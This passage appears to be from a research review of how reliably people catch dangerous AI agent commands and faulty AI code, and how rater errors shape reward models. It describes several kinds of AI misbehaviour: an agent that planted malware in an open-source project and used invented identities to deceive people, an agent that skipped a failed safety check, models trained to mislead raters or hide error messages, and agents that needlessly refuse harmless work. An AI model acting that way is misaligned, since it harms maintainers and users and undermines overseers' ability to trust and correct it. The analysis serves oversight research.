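| The author attempted a fix | 78 (41%) | 48 (39%) |
| People acknowledged the concern but did not fix it in that change | 56 (30%) | 44 (36%) |
| People discussed the concern and dismissed it | 49 (26%) | 18 (15%) |
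| Nobody responded | 5 (3%) | 11 (9%) |

Some of the unfixed concerns were not failures. Participants in the discussions concluded that the reviewer was mistaken in 35 cases and that the behaviour was an acceptable design choice in 32 others. In 42 of the acknowledged cases, they agreed to fix the problem in a separate change, although Charoenwet and colleagues could not always trace whether anyone did.

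The most worrying cases are the 58 in which people acknowledged the concern but could not agree on what to do. In 23 of them, the project accepted the change with no evidence that anyone had dealt with the problem. In one OpenSSL review, a reviewer objected to how the code checked certificates, which prove a server's identity. Others agreed the objection was valid and proposed different solutions, but the change went in as it was.

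Those 23 cases are about 7% of the concerns that the researchers could follow. If the same share applied to a team whose reviewers notice half of all flaws, the team would stop about 46% of flaws instead of 50%. Missed flaws would still be by far the larger problem, at least where reviewers can hold up a change until someone answers them.

Charoenwet and colleagues also found signs that reviewers overlook some kinds of flaw. Mistakes in handling blocks of memory accounted for 21% of OpenSSL's known vulnerabilities and 29% of PHP's, but less than 4% of the concerns reviewers raised in either project.

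Anthropic's classifier allowed 17% of the 52 real overeager actions in the company's test set. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed change to a project) has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. People may make the same mistake at a permission prompt if they see that a command deletes something and assume that the task requires it.

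If a person refuses a command at a permission prompt, the agent may look for another way to do the same thing, and the person may then need to recognise the same danger in a different command. In one example that Anthropic adapted from its incident log, a deployment failed a safety check and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check.

### How deliberate attacks came to light

In November 2003, an intruder altered a copy of the Linux kernel's source code, the core of the Linux operating system. The added lines looked like an error check but would have let an ordinary user take full control of a machine. Developers discovered the lines because the copy no longer matched the main version, and programmers worked out what the lines did only afterwards. The intruder had bypassed code review, so the case provides little evidence of whether reviewers would have noticed.

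A contributor to XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems include, did useful work on it for about two years and became one of its maintainers, the people who decide which changes to accept. The contributor then hid a backdoor in versions released in early 2024. Andres Freund, a software engineer at Microsoft, found it that March while investigating why remote logins were taking about half a second longer than usual, rather than by reviewing a change.

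An AI agent attempted something similar in July 2026, when the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well agents could solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had given them internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a real open-source project, then used invented identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The agent was running Anthropic's Mythos 5 model, and nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

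AISI says that a human maintainer caught the malicious code and refused to approve it. But much of the credit goes to a bystander, whom Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* identifies as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student looking for projects to contribute to. He posted a public warning that the change contained hidden malware. The agent replied that the change was harmless, and a second account it also controlled claimed to have checked the code and agreed.

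Demir told Reuters that these replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone wrongly. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) recounts that he ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Anthropic's Claude chatbot to help him assess it. The test and Claude's assessment both confirmed his suspicion, and the maintainer rejected the change. Nobody knows whether the maintainer would have rejected it without the warning.

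Demir noticed the danger before the agent replied, but the agent nearly talked him out of acting on it with its explanations. He could settle the question because he had a safe place to run the code and as much time as he needed. A developer who doubts a command at a permission prompt may have neither. AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, and that there was no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent.

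Attackers also persuade people to run harmful commands themselves. US government agencies have warned about scams called ClickFix, in which a web page shows a fake error message or a fake test to prove that the visitor is human. The page tells the visitor to fix the problem by copying and running a command, which typically installs malicious software. Victims have to take several steps, so reflexive clicking can't fully explain why they run the command. Many probably either trust the page's account of the command or can't tell what it does. Many victims are not programmers, so the scams are weak evidence about how developers would judge the same text.

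### Why these records give no catch rate

We know about the kernel change, the XZ backdoor and the malicious change in AISI's tests because someone noticed them. Any backdoors that nobody has discovered are missing from the list of known cases, so the list can't show how often reviewers miss one. Reports of scams have the opposite bias, because they come mostly from people who ran the command or investigated the damage. People who recognised the trick and closed the page usually leave no record.

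A company that keeps records of its agents' sessions could better measure how well users spot dangerous commands with an independent audit. Experts would examine a random sample of the commands that users saw at permission prompts, without knowing how the users had answered. If the experts judged 200 of the commands dangerous and users had refused 40 of those, the users' catch rate would be 20%. The audit would also give the false-alarm rate, which is the share of commands judged safe that users refused.

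If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, the experts in such an audit would have to examine about 200,000 commands to find 200 dangerous ones. The company could reduce this work by having a classifier choose which commands the experts see, but this would probably make users look better at recognising danger than they are. Anthropic's testers did worst on the commands that its classifier missed, and the experts would never see commands like those.

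## Studies of raters judging AI-written code and agent actions

Raters, whose judgements become training or evaluation data, usually have more time than people at a permission prompt, but they still miss many errors. In one experiment, paid code raters found far fewer planted bugs than an AI critic did. In another, people accepted many more wrong programs from a model after researchers trained it to pass simple tests like the ones people write.

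### How a rater's task differs from an approver's

A person at a permission prompt decides whether one action may go ahead, often within seconds, and bears the consequences. A rater judges finished work by an agent or model, usually with written guidelines and often with two versions side by side. In *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (2026), three engineers compared pairs of plans and programs for testing agents. Each had two hours of training, including five practice cases, and then spent an average of 68 minutes on each case. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers typically took 16 to 39 seconds to judge a request.

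Raters know less about a project than its developer does. A developer may remember that a folder holds the only copy of last year's results. A rater wouldn't know this, and loses nothing if the folder disappears. A company can give raters some stake in the answer by paying a bonus for accuracy, but the bonus doesn't help them know what the user meant.

The guidelines also affect which dangers the data records. In *PADMÉ* (2026), raters compare two agent conversations on a single criterion and ignore everything else, so a conversation in which the agent fails its task can still win. The policy the agent had to follow and the list of its tools are hidden until the rater clicks on them, and the instructions say that raters don't need them for most pairs. A rater who follows this advice may prefer a conversation in which the agent broke a rule. That is acceptable if the criterion is politeness,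 for example, but the label doesn't show that the rater judged the agent's behaviour to be safe.

### Raters with an AI critic

OpenAI now has an AI reviewer check every code change its engineers propose. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) reports that engineers change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer can search the whole project and run code. Its designers let it miss some more bugs to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a tool that is often wrong. They also warn that teams may treat a clean review as a guarantee.

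OpenAI built its earlier critic, CriticGPT, to help raters rather than engineers. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained it to write comments on faults in ChatGPT's code. They tested it on subtle bugs that contractors had added to ChatGPT's answers. The contractors described each bug as if they had just caught it in code review. They were also supposed to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, which made the planted bugs harder to find.

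Other contractors then reviewed the code. They came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT, had a median of five years' Python experience, and could run the code and look things up. They typically spent about 50 minutes on each review. Some worked alone, and others started from CriticGPT's comments, which they could keep, edit or delete. Finally, contractors who didn't know who had written each review judged whether it mentioned the planted bug and whether it reported any problems that weren't real.

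CriticGPT caught substantially more planted bugs than contractors working alone, but it also reported more false problems. Contractors using CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone. They reported fewer false problems than CriticGPT alone, but more than unaided contractors. The paper plots these results without giving exact percentages.

CriticGPT did better than human reviewers even though the choice of bugs should have favoured people. Contractors had tried to plant bugs that an AI critic would sometimes miss. McAleese and colleagues also used real ChatGPT errors that an earlier rater had already caught, and contractors still preferred CriticGPT's reviews to human ones 63% of the time. After reading some of the human reviews, the researchers concluded that contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, secondly because they lacked specialist knowledge (for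 example of a particular Python library), and thirdly because some bugs were hard.

OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) reported that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". That figure measures how often another contractor preferred the assisted review, and it would be 50% if the help made no difference. It doesn't measure how many bugs assisted raters caught, or how many more they caught than unassisted raters. OpenAI also acknowledged that raters sometimes gave wrong labels after reading about a bug that CriticGPT had invented.

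CriticGPT also found faults in training data that a rater had called "flawless", though most of these tasks did not involve code. When it reported a problem, a second person reviewed the answer with its comments and agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without comments, a second person rated a "flawless" answer similarly badly 6% of the time. The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had picked out, so it doesn't mean that a quarter of the "flawless" data was bad. Those answers were probably worse to begin with, so the comparison doesn't show that the comments made people four times as good at noticing faults.

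Even experts disagree about which of an AI reviewer's comments are false alarms, so any count of false alarms depends partly on the rater. For *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), three experts sorted review comments into real bugs, valid suggestions and noise, and agreement between pairs of experts ranged from 0.48 to 0.75.

More recent evidence suggests that people and AI reviewers notice different things. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) covers changes to projects' instruction files for coding agents. Human reviewers had raised 1,912 concerns that experts judged valid. Three AI reviewers, given the same changes, each raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of those concerns, and 6.9% combined. People more often objected that something was missing, untrue or out of date, while the AI reviewers commented more on formatting and broken references. The test counts only concerns that a person had already raised,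 so it can't show how many valid ones people missed. Still, the result is a reason not to expect a critic that is good at finding bugs to be as good at judging whether a rule should exist.

### When a model learns what people check

People often test a program on a simple example, which a program with a serious fault can still pass. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people worked with an agent on tasks that contained silent defects, which cause no visible error. One program handled refunds wrongly, and rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code would not necessarily have revealed this. Some participants saw evidence of a defect but didn't deal with it successfully.

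Training can make such faults more common in the programs people see. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), ten computer science and electronics students judged whether Python programs were correct. They had ten minutes for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct answers. The programs came from one model before and after further training, and the students did not know which were which.

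| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Students' verdict was wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Students accepted a wrong program (miss rate) | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The second row covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to a different mix of problems. Training barely changed how often the programs were correct, but the students approved 14.3 percentage points more of them.

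In the programming part of the experiment, the model was trained on an automatic imitation of human approval, although people often describe the result as coming from training on approval itself. A pilot study had found that people wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two easiest of each problem's official tests, which numbered about 34 on average. This score had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, nearly as high as the 0.63 between one student and another, and higher than the 0.49 between the verdicts and whether the program was correct.

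Rewarding a model for passing easy tests predictably made it better at passing them, but more surprisingly, its programs also passed tests that students wrote themselves. Before training, wrong programs typically failed the first test a student wrote, whereas afterwards some passed all three to five of the student's tests. One of these passed only 26.8% of the official tests, while the earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3%. The trained model's wrong programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic, so students had to rely more on testing.

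The students spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540), so they do not seem to have become lazier. Nine of the ten made more errors after the training, but with so few people the statistical evidence is weak (p = 0.049, just under the usual limit of 0.05). Professionals with an hour might catch more. The programs were also solutions to puzzles rather than attempts to do harm, although a backup program that skips one folder would pass the same sort of quick test.

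The result probably isn't specific to programming, since Wen and colleagues found a similar effect when people judged answers about a long text. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) describes their study as the closest prior result to its own work on invented references. An answer with a fake reference looks as well supported as one with a real reference until someone looks the reference up, and companies usually skip this expensive step when they collect preference labels.

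### Agreement about what is unsafe

Researchers who build collections of safe and unsafe agent behaviour often ask several people to label the same items, but early work did not always compare their labels with each other. *R-Judge* (2024), for example, reports an average correlation of 0.91 between human and GPT-4 scores on 50 unsafe samples. That supports using GPT-4 for scoring, but it doesn't show whether people agree about which behaviour is unsafe.

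The simplest measure is the share of items to which two people give the same label. This can be high by chance when one label is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here, *p*ₒ is the share of items on which the two raters agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance if each used the labels as often as before but their choices were unrelated. Suppose two raters label 100 agent actions in each of two invented collections:

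| | Mostly safe actions | Mixed actions |
|---|---|---|
| Both say unsafe | 5 | 45 |
| Only one says unsafe | 10 (5 each) | 10 (5 each) |
| Both say safe | 85 | 45 |
| Observed agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 82% | 50% |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first collection, each rater calls 10% of the actions unsafe, so chance agreement is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82%. The raters agree on 90% of actions in both collections, but in the first they agree on only 5 of the 15 actions that at least one of them calls unsafe.

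Correcting for chance agreement matters for some recent figures. In *AgentBoundary* (2026), people asked to flag misuse of a tool gave the same answer 98.6% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would be 0.97 if each person had flagged half the cases, but only about 0.3 if each had flagged 1%, because chance alone would then produce 98.0% agreement.

Some studies report good agreement between raters even after correcting for chance. Experts who marked harmful steps for *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025) reached a Fleiss' kappa of 0.82. For *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two people labelled 198 outputs from agents that operate phones, and the 95% interval for kappa was 0.69 to 0.85. These values are well above the 0.52 in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, so trained people with clear definitions can apply safety labels fairly consistently.

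Raters can agree with each other and still be wrong. Suppose that 20 of 100 actions are dangerous, 10 obviously and 10 in disguise. Two raters who flag every obvious danger, miss every disguised one and flag no safe actions will agree on all 100. Their kappa is 1, but their catch rate is only 50%. Raters are likely to miss the same dangers, since most players of the scalex.dev game approved `npm run analyze` and most of Braz and colleagues' reviewers missed the unchecked quantity.

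To measure raters' accuracy, researchers need answers from another source. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), raters labelled faults in code before the researchers obtained an earlier team's list of defects. Eleven of the listed defects were among the cases the raters had labelled, and they agreed with the earlier team on nine. The earlier team could also be wrong, but it is less likely to have made the same mistakes.

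Reported agreement may also be higher than it would be on ordinary work, because researchers remove difficult items. *AURA-Eval* (2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha (another measure that corrects for chance) of 0.74 after dropping eight samples as ambiguous. *Aligning Agents via Planning* first discarded pairs that its model judges could not settle, and two people then reached a kappa of 0.86. Removing such cases is sensible when building a test, but agents will still encounter them in real work.

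### Disagreeing about facts and about permission

Suppose a user asks an agent to "tidy up the project folder" and the agent runs `git clean -fdx`. This deletes every file in the folder that the version-control tool Git isn't tracking, including files Git has been told to ignore, such as private settings. A rater may call the command safe because they think it removes only temporary files. Running the command on a copy of the folder would correct this factual mistake.

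Two raters may both know exactly what a command deletes but disagree about whether the user's request to "tidy up" gave the agent permission to delete it. To settle this, they need to check the user's instructions or the project's rules or, best of all, ask the user, because running the command won't show what the user allowed. Adding more raters would show how people commonly read the request, which may not be what this user meant.

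Written rules can settle some of these disagreements in advance. *LPS-Bench* (2026) gave two people specific safety criteria for each case, and they agreed on 210 of 216 agent runs, or 97.2%. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of people judged whether an agent had stayed within its stated authority and safety boundaries, and they agreed on 128 of 160 runs, or 80%. When there are only two labels, 80% agreement means a kappa of about 0.6 at most. The two studies used different agents and tasks, so the written criteria may not account for the whole gap. Where the criteria did help, the high agreement shows that people can apply a rule, but it is little evidence that the user would have chosen that rule.

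Raters who know that an agent's run was unsafe can still find it hard to identify the agent's mistake. For *ATBench* (2026), three graduate students each labelled 50 unsafe runs. They matched the audited labels 85% of the time on where the risk came from and on what harm resulted, but only 67% of the time on how the agent had failed. For example, a rater may see that files are gone but be unsure whether the agent misread the command or exceeded its instructions.

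Most datasets store a single label, such as "unsafe", which doesn't separate what an action would do from whether the user allowed it. Raters could instead answer these as two questions. Their answers to the first would show which raters need better information about commands. Disagreement about the second would sometimes mean that the request was unclear, as it was in four of the eight samples that AURA-Eval dropped. In those cases the agent probably should have asked the user before acting.

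### Choosing between two commands

No published study appears to have measured how often raters choose the safe command when shown two shell commands, one of them known to be dangerous. Having raters choose between commands would remove much of the effect of general caution, since a rater can't reject both. Ann and Ben, the invented reviewers with very different catch rates, would probably do about equally well on such pairs.

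McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a hard programming problem, only one of which passed the tests. Contractors had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed and could not run the code. They did worse as the problems got harder, and comments from an early version of the researchers' code-critiquing model did not help significantly. The researchers had looked for problems on which people would struggle, so the contractors' accuracy can't be used to estimate how well people compare everyday programs. The study also tested whether contractors could identify incorrect code, not dangerous code.

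In *Subjective Code Preferences in Experts and Large Language Models* (2026), 73 people compared many pairs of programs that both solved the same problem. The raters were told how the two programs differed, for example that one had more comments, and said which they preferred. This kind of study can show what programmers like, but not whether they would notice a fault nobody had pointed out.

Style could even lead raters to do worse than guessing. In *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), AI judges compared correct programs with incorrect ones written by GPT-4. They preferred the correct program only 26% to 42% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. The incorrect programs may have looked more polished. When a judge could run code, it chose the correct program about 70% of the time. People may not have the same preferences as AI judges,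 but they could make a similar mistake if the dangerous command came with a neater explanation than the safe one.

A study of shell commands should vary style separately from danger, so that the dangerous command is sometimes the tidier one and sometimes the messier one. It should also ask raters to explain their choices, since a choice alone doesn't show whether the rater noticed the danger.

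## What reviewers' errors do to preference labels

The damage from approving a dangerous command at a permission prompt is usually limited to what that command can reach, but a rater who prefers a dangerous command can affect everyone who later uses the agent, because training pushes the agent towards what raters chose. If raters overlooked danger as often as Anthropic's testers did, and the dangerous command tended to look better, a reward model would learn to score it above the safe one, and collecting more labels of the same kind would make that result more certain.

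### From choices to rewards

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by pairwise contests. Each action has a reward *R*, and the probability that a rater prefers action A to action B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_A - R_B)}}$$

Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the raters' choices as well as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. If A wins a share *w* of its comparisons with B, the best fit is

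$$R_A - R_B = \ln\frac{w}{1-w}$$

Adding 10 to every reward would leave all these probabilities unchanged, so no particular reward value separates safe actions from dangerous ones. The formula also uses how often an action loses as a measure of how bad it is. A wordy answer that loses 90% of its comparisons gets a reward 2.2 lower than its rival's, while a command that wipes a disk gets one only 1.1 lower if it loses just 75% because some raters don't notice the danger.

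### When the dangerous command scores higher

Suppose a rater compares a dangerous command with a safe one. With probability *r*, the rater notices the danger and picks the safe command. Otherwise the rater goes by appearances and picks the dangerous command with probability *q*, perhaps because it looks quicker. An agent that skips a failed safety check and finishes a deployment, for example, can look more successful than one that stops to investigate. The dangerous command then wins a share

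$$w = (1-r)\,q$$

of the comparisons. Its learned reward is higher if it wins more than half of them, which happens when

$$r < 1 - \frac{1}{2q}$$

If *q* is 0.7, the threshold is about 0.29. With that value of *q*, the catch rates from Anthropic's experiment and the scalex.dev game give:

| Catch rate used for *r* | Dangerous command wins | Its reward compared with the safe command's |
|---|---|---|
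| 13.6% (Anthropic's testers) | 60% | 0.43 higher |
| 35.3% (game players, `npm run analyze`) | 45% | 0.19 lower |
| 66.3% (game players, all threats) | 24% | 1.18 lower |
| 88.3% (game players, obviously destructive commands) | 8% | 2.42 lower |

These catch rates come from people who approved or refused one command at a time, so they may not hold for raters comparing two commands. A safe command alongside a dangerous one might make the danger easier to see, and raters usually have more time. But raters have less reason to care, since nothing of theirs is at risk. The value of *q* is invented, and no published study appears to have measured it for shell commands.

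Whether the order reverses depends heavily on *q*. If *q* is 0.5 or below, the dangerous command can never win more than half its comparisons, so even raters who notice nothing won't reverse the order. The threshold for *r* is 17% when *q* is 0.6 and 50% when *q* is 1, so raters who catch more than half of dangers won't reverse the order whatever *q* is. At the catch rate of Anthropic's testers, a *q* above 0.58, which is only a mild preference for how the dangerous command looks, is enough to reverse it.

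An average catch rate can hide a kind of danger for which reviewers prefer the dangerous command more often than not. If *q* were 0.8, the disguised command `npm run analyze` would win about 52% of its comparisons, and an obviously destructive command would win about 9%. Training on these labels would teach an agent to avoid obviously destructive commands but prefer the disguised one.

A reward model that ranks safe commands above dangerous ones may still not protect users. It has to generalise to situations that no rater has seen, where a big enough advantage of another kind can outweigh a penalty of 1.18. That might happen when only the dangerous command finishes the task.

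### How training enlarges the error

After fitting the reward model, developers train the agent to earn high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, set out what happens at the ideal end of this process. If λ is the strength of the penalty, training multiplies the odds of the dangerous command, relative to the safe one, by

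$$e^{(R_{\text{dangerous}} - R_{\text{safe}})/\lambda}$$

Suppose an agent initially chooses the dangerous command 1% of the time and the safe one 99%, and λ is 0.1. A lead of 0.43 multiplies the odds of choosing the dangerous command by about 70, so the agent ends up choosing it about 42% of the time. With a deficit of 1.18, the agent almost never chooses it. Real training doesn't fully reach this ideal result, but it changes the agent's choices in the same direction.

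Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) observed this effect with flattery in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. For each of many questions, they used public reward models to score 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, the winning answer agreed with the user more often on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and less often on the others.

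Shapira and colleagues also warn that a few large losses can outweigh many narrow wins in such an average. If four out of five kinds of dangerous command won 60% of their comparisons and the fifth, a notorious one, won 1%, the dangerous commands would score 0.59 lower on average. A company that checked only the average would be satisfied, but training would still push the agent towards four of the five kinds.

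Raters' catch rate may also fall as a model's training goes on. In the study by Wen and colleagues, students who tested programs accepted more wrong ones after the model was trained. The other part of the study used a reward model fitted to users' votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. In that part, evaluators accepted 46.7% of wrong answers about a long text before training and 70.2% after. If the catch rate for dangerous commands fell by the same amount, from 53% to 30%, the dangerous commands' share of wins at a *q* of 0.7 would rise from 33% to 49%, almost a tie.

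### Random mistakes and shared ones

Not every wrong label is this harmful. Suppose raters sometimes press the wrong button, which flips a share ε of the labels regardless of what the commands look like. An action that would have won a share *w* now wins

$$w' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,w$$

If the safe command would have won 90% of its comparisons with correct labels, it wins 74% when 20% of the labels flip. Its lead in reward shrinks from 2.2 to about 1.05. It stays ahead as long as fewer than half the labels flip, and a company can make up for the lost precision by collecting more labels.

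In tests, reward models still learned from preference labels with many random errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew labels at random from the Bradley–Terry model, which made 33.6% of 300,000 labels differ from the noiseless ones. Learning followed much the same trend as with noiseless labels, although the paper's theory predicts that the trend takes more comparisons to appear. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models trained on labels with 25% random corruption scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark, which the paper calls competitive with training on clean labels. With entirely random labels, the score fell to 0.532, close to guessing. Scores in the benchmark's safety category held up especially well.

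Missing a danger is a different kind of error because it depends on what the command looks like. If all raters tend to miss disguised commands, their mistakes push the labels in the same direction. With *r* at 13.6% and *q* at 0.7, the dangerous command has about an 86% chance of leading after 25 labels and is virtually certain to lead after 1,000. Shapira and colleagues prove a general version of this for flattery. A bias in raters' choices decides which kind of answer gets a higher reward, even with unlimited data and a reward model flexible enough to fit those choices exactly.

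The same person's errors can also shift with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesise that strained or distressed raters may prefer different answers, but they have no direct evidence from preference raters. If a share *f* of labels comes from raters in that state, and the state changes the chance of a given choice by δ, the overall chance of that choice shifts by *f*δ, however many people take part.

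Their formula applies equally well to tiredness. Suppose fresh raters notice 40% of dangers and tired ones notice 10%. At a *q* of 0.7, the dangerous command wins 42% of comparisons with fresh raters and 63% with tired ones. It wins most comparisons overall once tired raters supply more than about 38% of the labels. Longer shifts could therefore reverse what a company's agent learns.

Some methods for cleaning up labels would not help here. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) gives less weight to labels that look unreliable. In simulations where up to 40% of labels were randomly flipped, it recovered the true preferences slightly more accurately than a rival method designed for such noise. But when 60% of raters prefer the dangerous command, the correct labels are in the minority, and a method that looks for labels out of line with the rest could easily discard them.

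A reward model can also learn a faulty rule when every label is correct. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) deals with reward models that rely on surface cues because those cues predict which answer people chose. If the shorter of two harmless commands is usually better, raters will rightly prefer it, and the reward model may favour a short command that deletes too much.

### When raters cannot see what happened

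Sometimes a rater misses the danger because the screen doesn't show it. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this case with an agent that runs commands in a terminal and a rater who sees only a log of the output.

In their model, the rater reads the log, forms a belief about what probably happened, and prefers the run that seems better under that belief. Standard training treats this choice as a judgement of what really happened, so it learns to reward runs that look good in the log.

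In one example, an agent can install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a toolkit for computing on graphics cards. The CUDA installation may fail, and the agent can discard any error messages. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the rater can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried to install it. A rater who thinks a hidden failure is unlikely will prefer that log to one with an error message, and training will reward the agent for hiding errors.

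Too much suspicion also distorts preference labels. In another example, the agent must install NumPy, a Python library, and a successful installation normally leaves no message. A rater who assumes that silence means the agent skipped the task will reward it for a long, detailed log, even though the rater would prefer not to read one.

Lang and colleagues prove that these two failures are general, provided that the same events always produce the same log. If no behaviour both is the best and looks the best to raters, an agent trained to look best must differ from a truly optimal one in at least one of two ways. It makes raters overestimate its work by more ("deceptive inflation"), or it does worse work to avoid being underrated ("overjustification").

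Developers could try to correct for this by modelling what raters believe. In three of four small simulations where standard training failed, this correction led to the best behaviour, though Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck. Even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs can leave some of the rater's preferences unknown. For example, a successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was discarding errors, so the labels contain no information about whether the rater would mind the agent discarding them.

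The raters in these simulations were simple formulas, and real raters can ask for more information. But the same limit applies to commands whose danger depends on the state of the machine. A rater who sees only an `rm -rf` on a build folder doesn't know whether `/home` currently appears inside it, and will make the same choice either way. The reward model therefore can't learn the difference from those labels.

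### What false alarms teach an agent

False alarms can also reverse the order. Suppose a rater compares a useful, harmless command with a more cautious alternative, such as leaving the job unfinished. With probability *a*, the rater wrongly suspects the useful command and picks the alternative. Otherwise the rater picks the useful command with probability *u*, so it is chosen in (1 − *a*)*u* of the comparisons.

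Players of the scalex.dev game blocked `rm -rf dist/`, which is usually harmless, 45% of the time. If raters rejected it equally often as dangerous, and otherwise preferred it 90% of the time, they would choose it in 49.5% of comparisons, and it would score slightly below the more cautious alternative. Players blocked a harmless change to npm's settings 59% of the time, and on the same assumptions raters would choose it in only 37% of comparisons. Players blocked these two unusually often, so most useful commands should do better.

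An agent trained on such labels may learn to avoid words that raters associate with danger. *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) summarises earlier research that found chat models refuse safe requests because they react to certain words rather than to meaning. A coding agent that did the same might refuse to clear a build folder with `rm`, or clear it by running a script with a harmless-sounding name. The script would be harder for a person to check, and raters would be less likely to object to it.

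Safety training can make agents less useful. *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) trained several small models to refuse harmful requests in writing, then tested whether they still used tools. Three models used tools much less on harmful requests and kept 94.9% to 99.0% of their tool use on harmless ones. A fourth kept 80.7% on harmless requests, and two others stopped using tools on them altogether. The study ran each training only once and did not use preference labels, so its results don't show how often raters' false alarms would cause such losses.

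A test that counts only dangerous actions would give a perfect score to an agent that did nothing, but a company can detect needless refusals by scoring them separately. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for agents, counts a refusal as needless when the request was safe and neither the rules nor the state of the system gave a valid reason to refuse.

### Adding more raters

Asking three people instead of one helps only under some rules for combining their answers. If each notices a danger independently with probability *r*, the chances that at least two notice it, and that at least one does, are

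$$\text{majority} = 3r^2(1-r) + r^3 \qquad\qquad \text{any one} = 1 - (1-r)^3$$

The same formulas apply to false alarms. The false-alarm rates below are assumed.

| | One rater | Majority of three | Any one objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate, if each rater catches 13.6% | 13.6% | 5.0% | 35.5% |
| Catch rate, if each rater catches 66.3% | 66.3% | 73.6% | 96.2% |
| False alarms, if each rater's rate is 3% | 3.0% | 0.3% | 8.7% |
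| False alarms, if each rater's rate is 20% | 20.0% | 10.4% | 48.8% |

Taking a majority vote reduces errors if each rater is usually right, but increases them if each is usually wrong. With a catch rate of 13.6% and a *q* of 0.7, the dangerous command wins 65% of comparisons instead of 60% if the company takes a majority of the raters' choices, rather than of their objections. In the scalex.dev game, a majority of three players would have approved `npm run analyze` about 71% of the time, compared with 64.7% for a single player.

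Counting an objection from any one rater raises the catch rate from 13.6% to 35.5%, just above the threshold of about 29%. If a single rater's choice settles the pairs nobody objects to, the dangerous command would win about 45% of all pairs. The company would need eight such raters to match the game players' 66.3%. With a false-alarm rate of 3% each, at least one of the eight would object to about 22% of harmless commands. The company would also have to ask raters whether they noticed a danger, because an ordinary preference label doesn't record that.

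Real raters are unlikely to be independent. In the worst case, they would all recognise the same 13.6% of dangers, and the any-one rule would catch no more than that. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk illustrate how much shared conditions can matter with an example of 1,000 raters working in groups of 200. If judgements within a group have a correlation of 0.1, the 1,000 raters provide only as much information as about 48 independent ones. Nobody has measured this correlation among preference raters. Choosing raters with different training and employers should help more than adding colleagues who read the same guidelines.

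### Testing raters with known dangers

A company can measure its raters' catch rate by mixing in pairs that contain a known dangerous command, much as the organisers of the Pvote review inserted flaws and Anthropic swapped in one dangerous prompt. It doesn't need many such pairs to identify very poor raters. If raters must notice the danger in at least four of ten test pairs to pass, about 4% of those with a true catch rate of 13.6% would pass, and about 2% of those with a true catch rate of 66.3% would fail.

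Such a test should require raters to name the danger as well as pick the safe command. It should also include harmless commands that look alarming, or the company will select raters who object to everything.

Test pairs can also correct the training data, because their labels are known to be right. In the example where the dangerous command wins 60% of comparisons, correct labels would have to make up about 17% of the total to lower that share to 50%. This works only if the reward model generalises to other commands with the same danger, and only for dangers that somebody has thought of, because the company has no correct labels to add for the rest.

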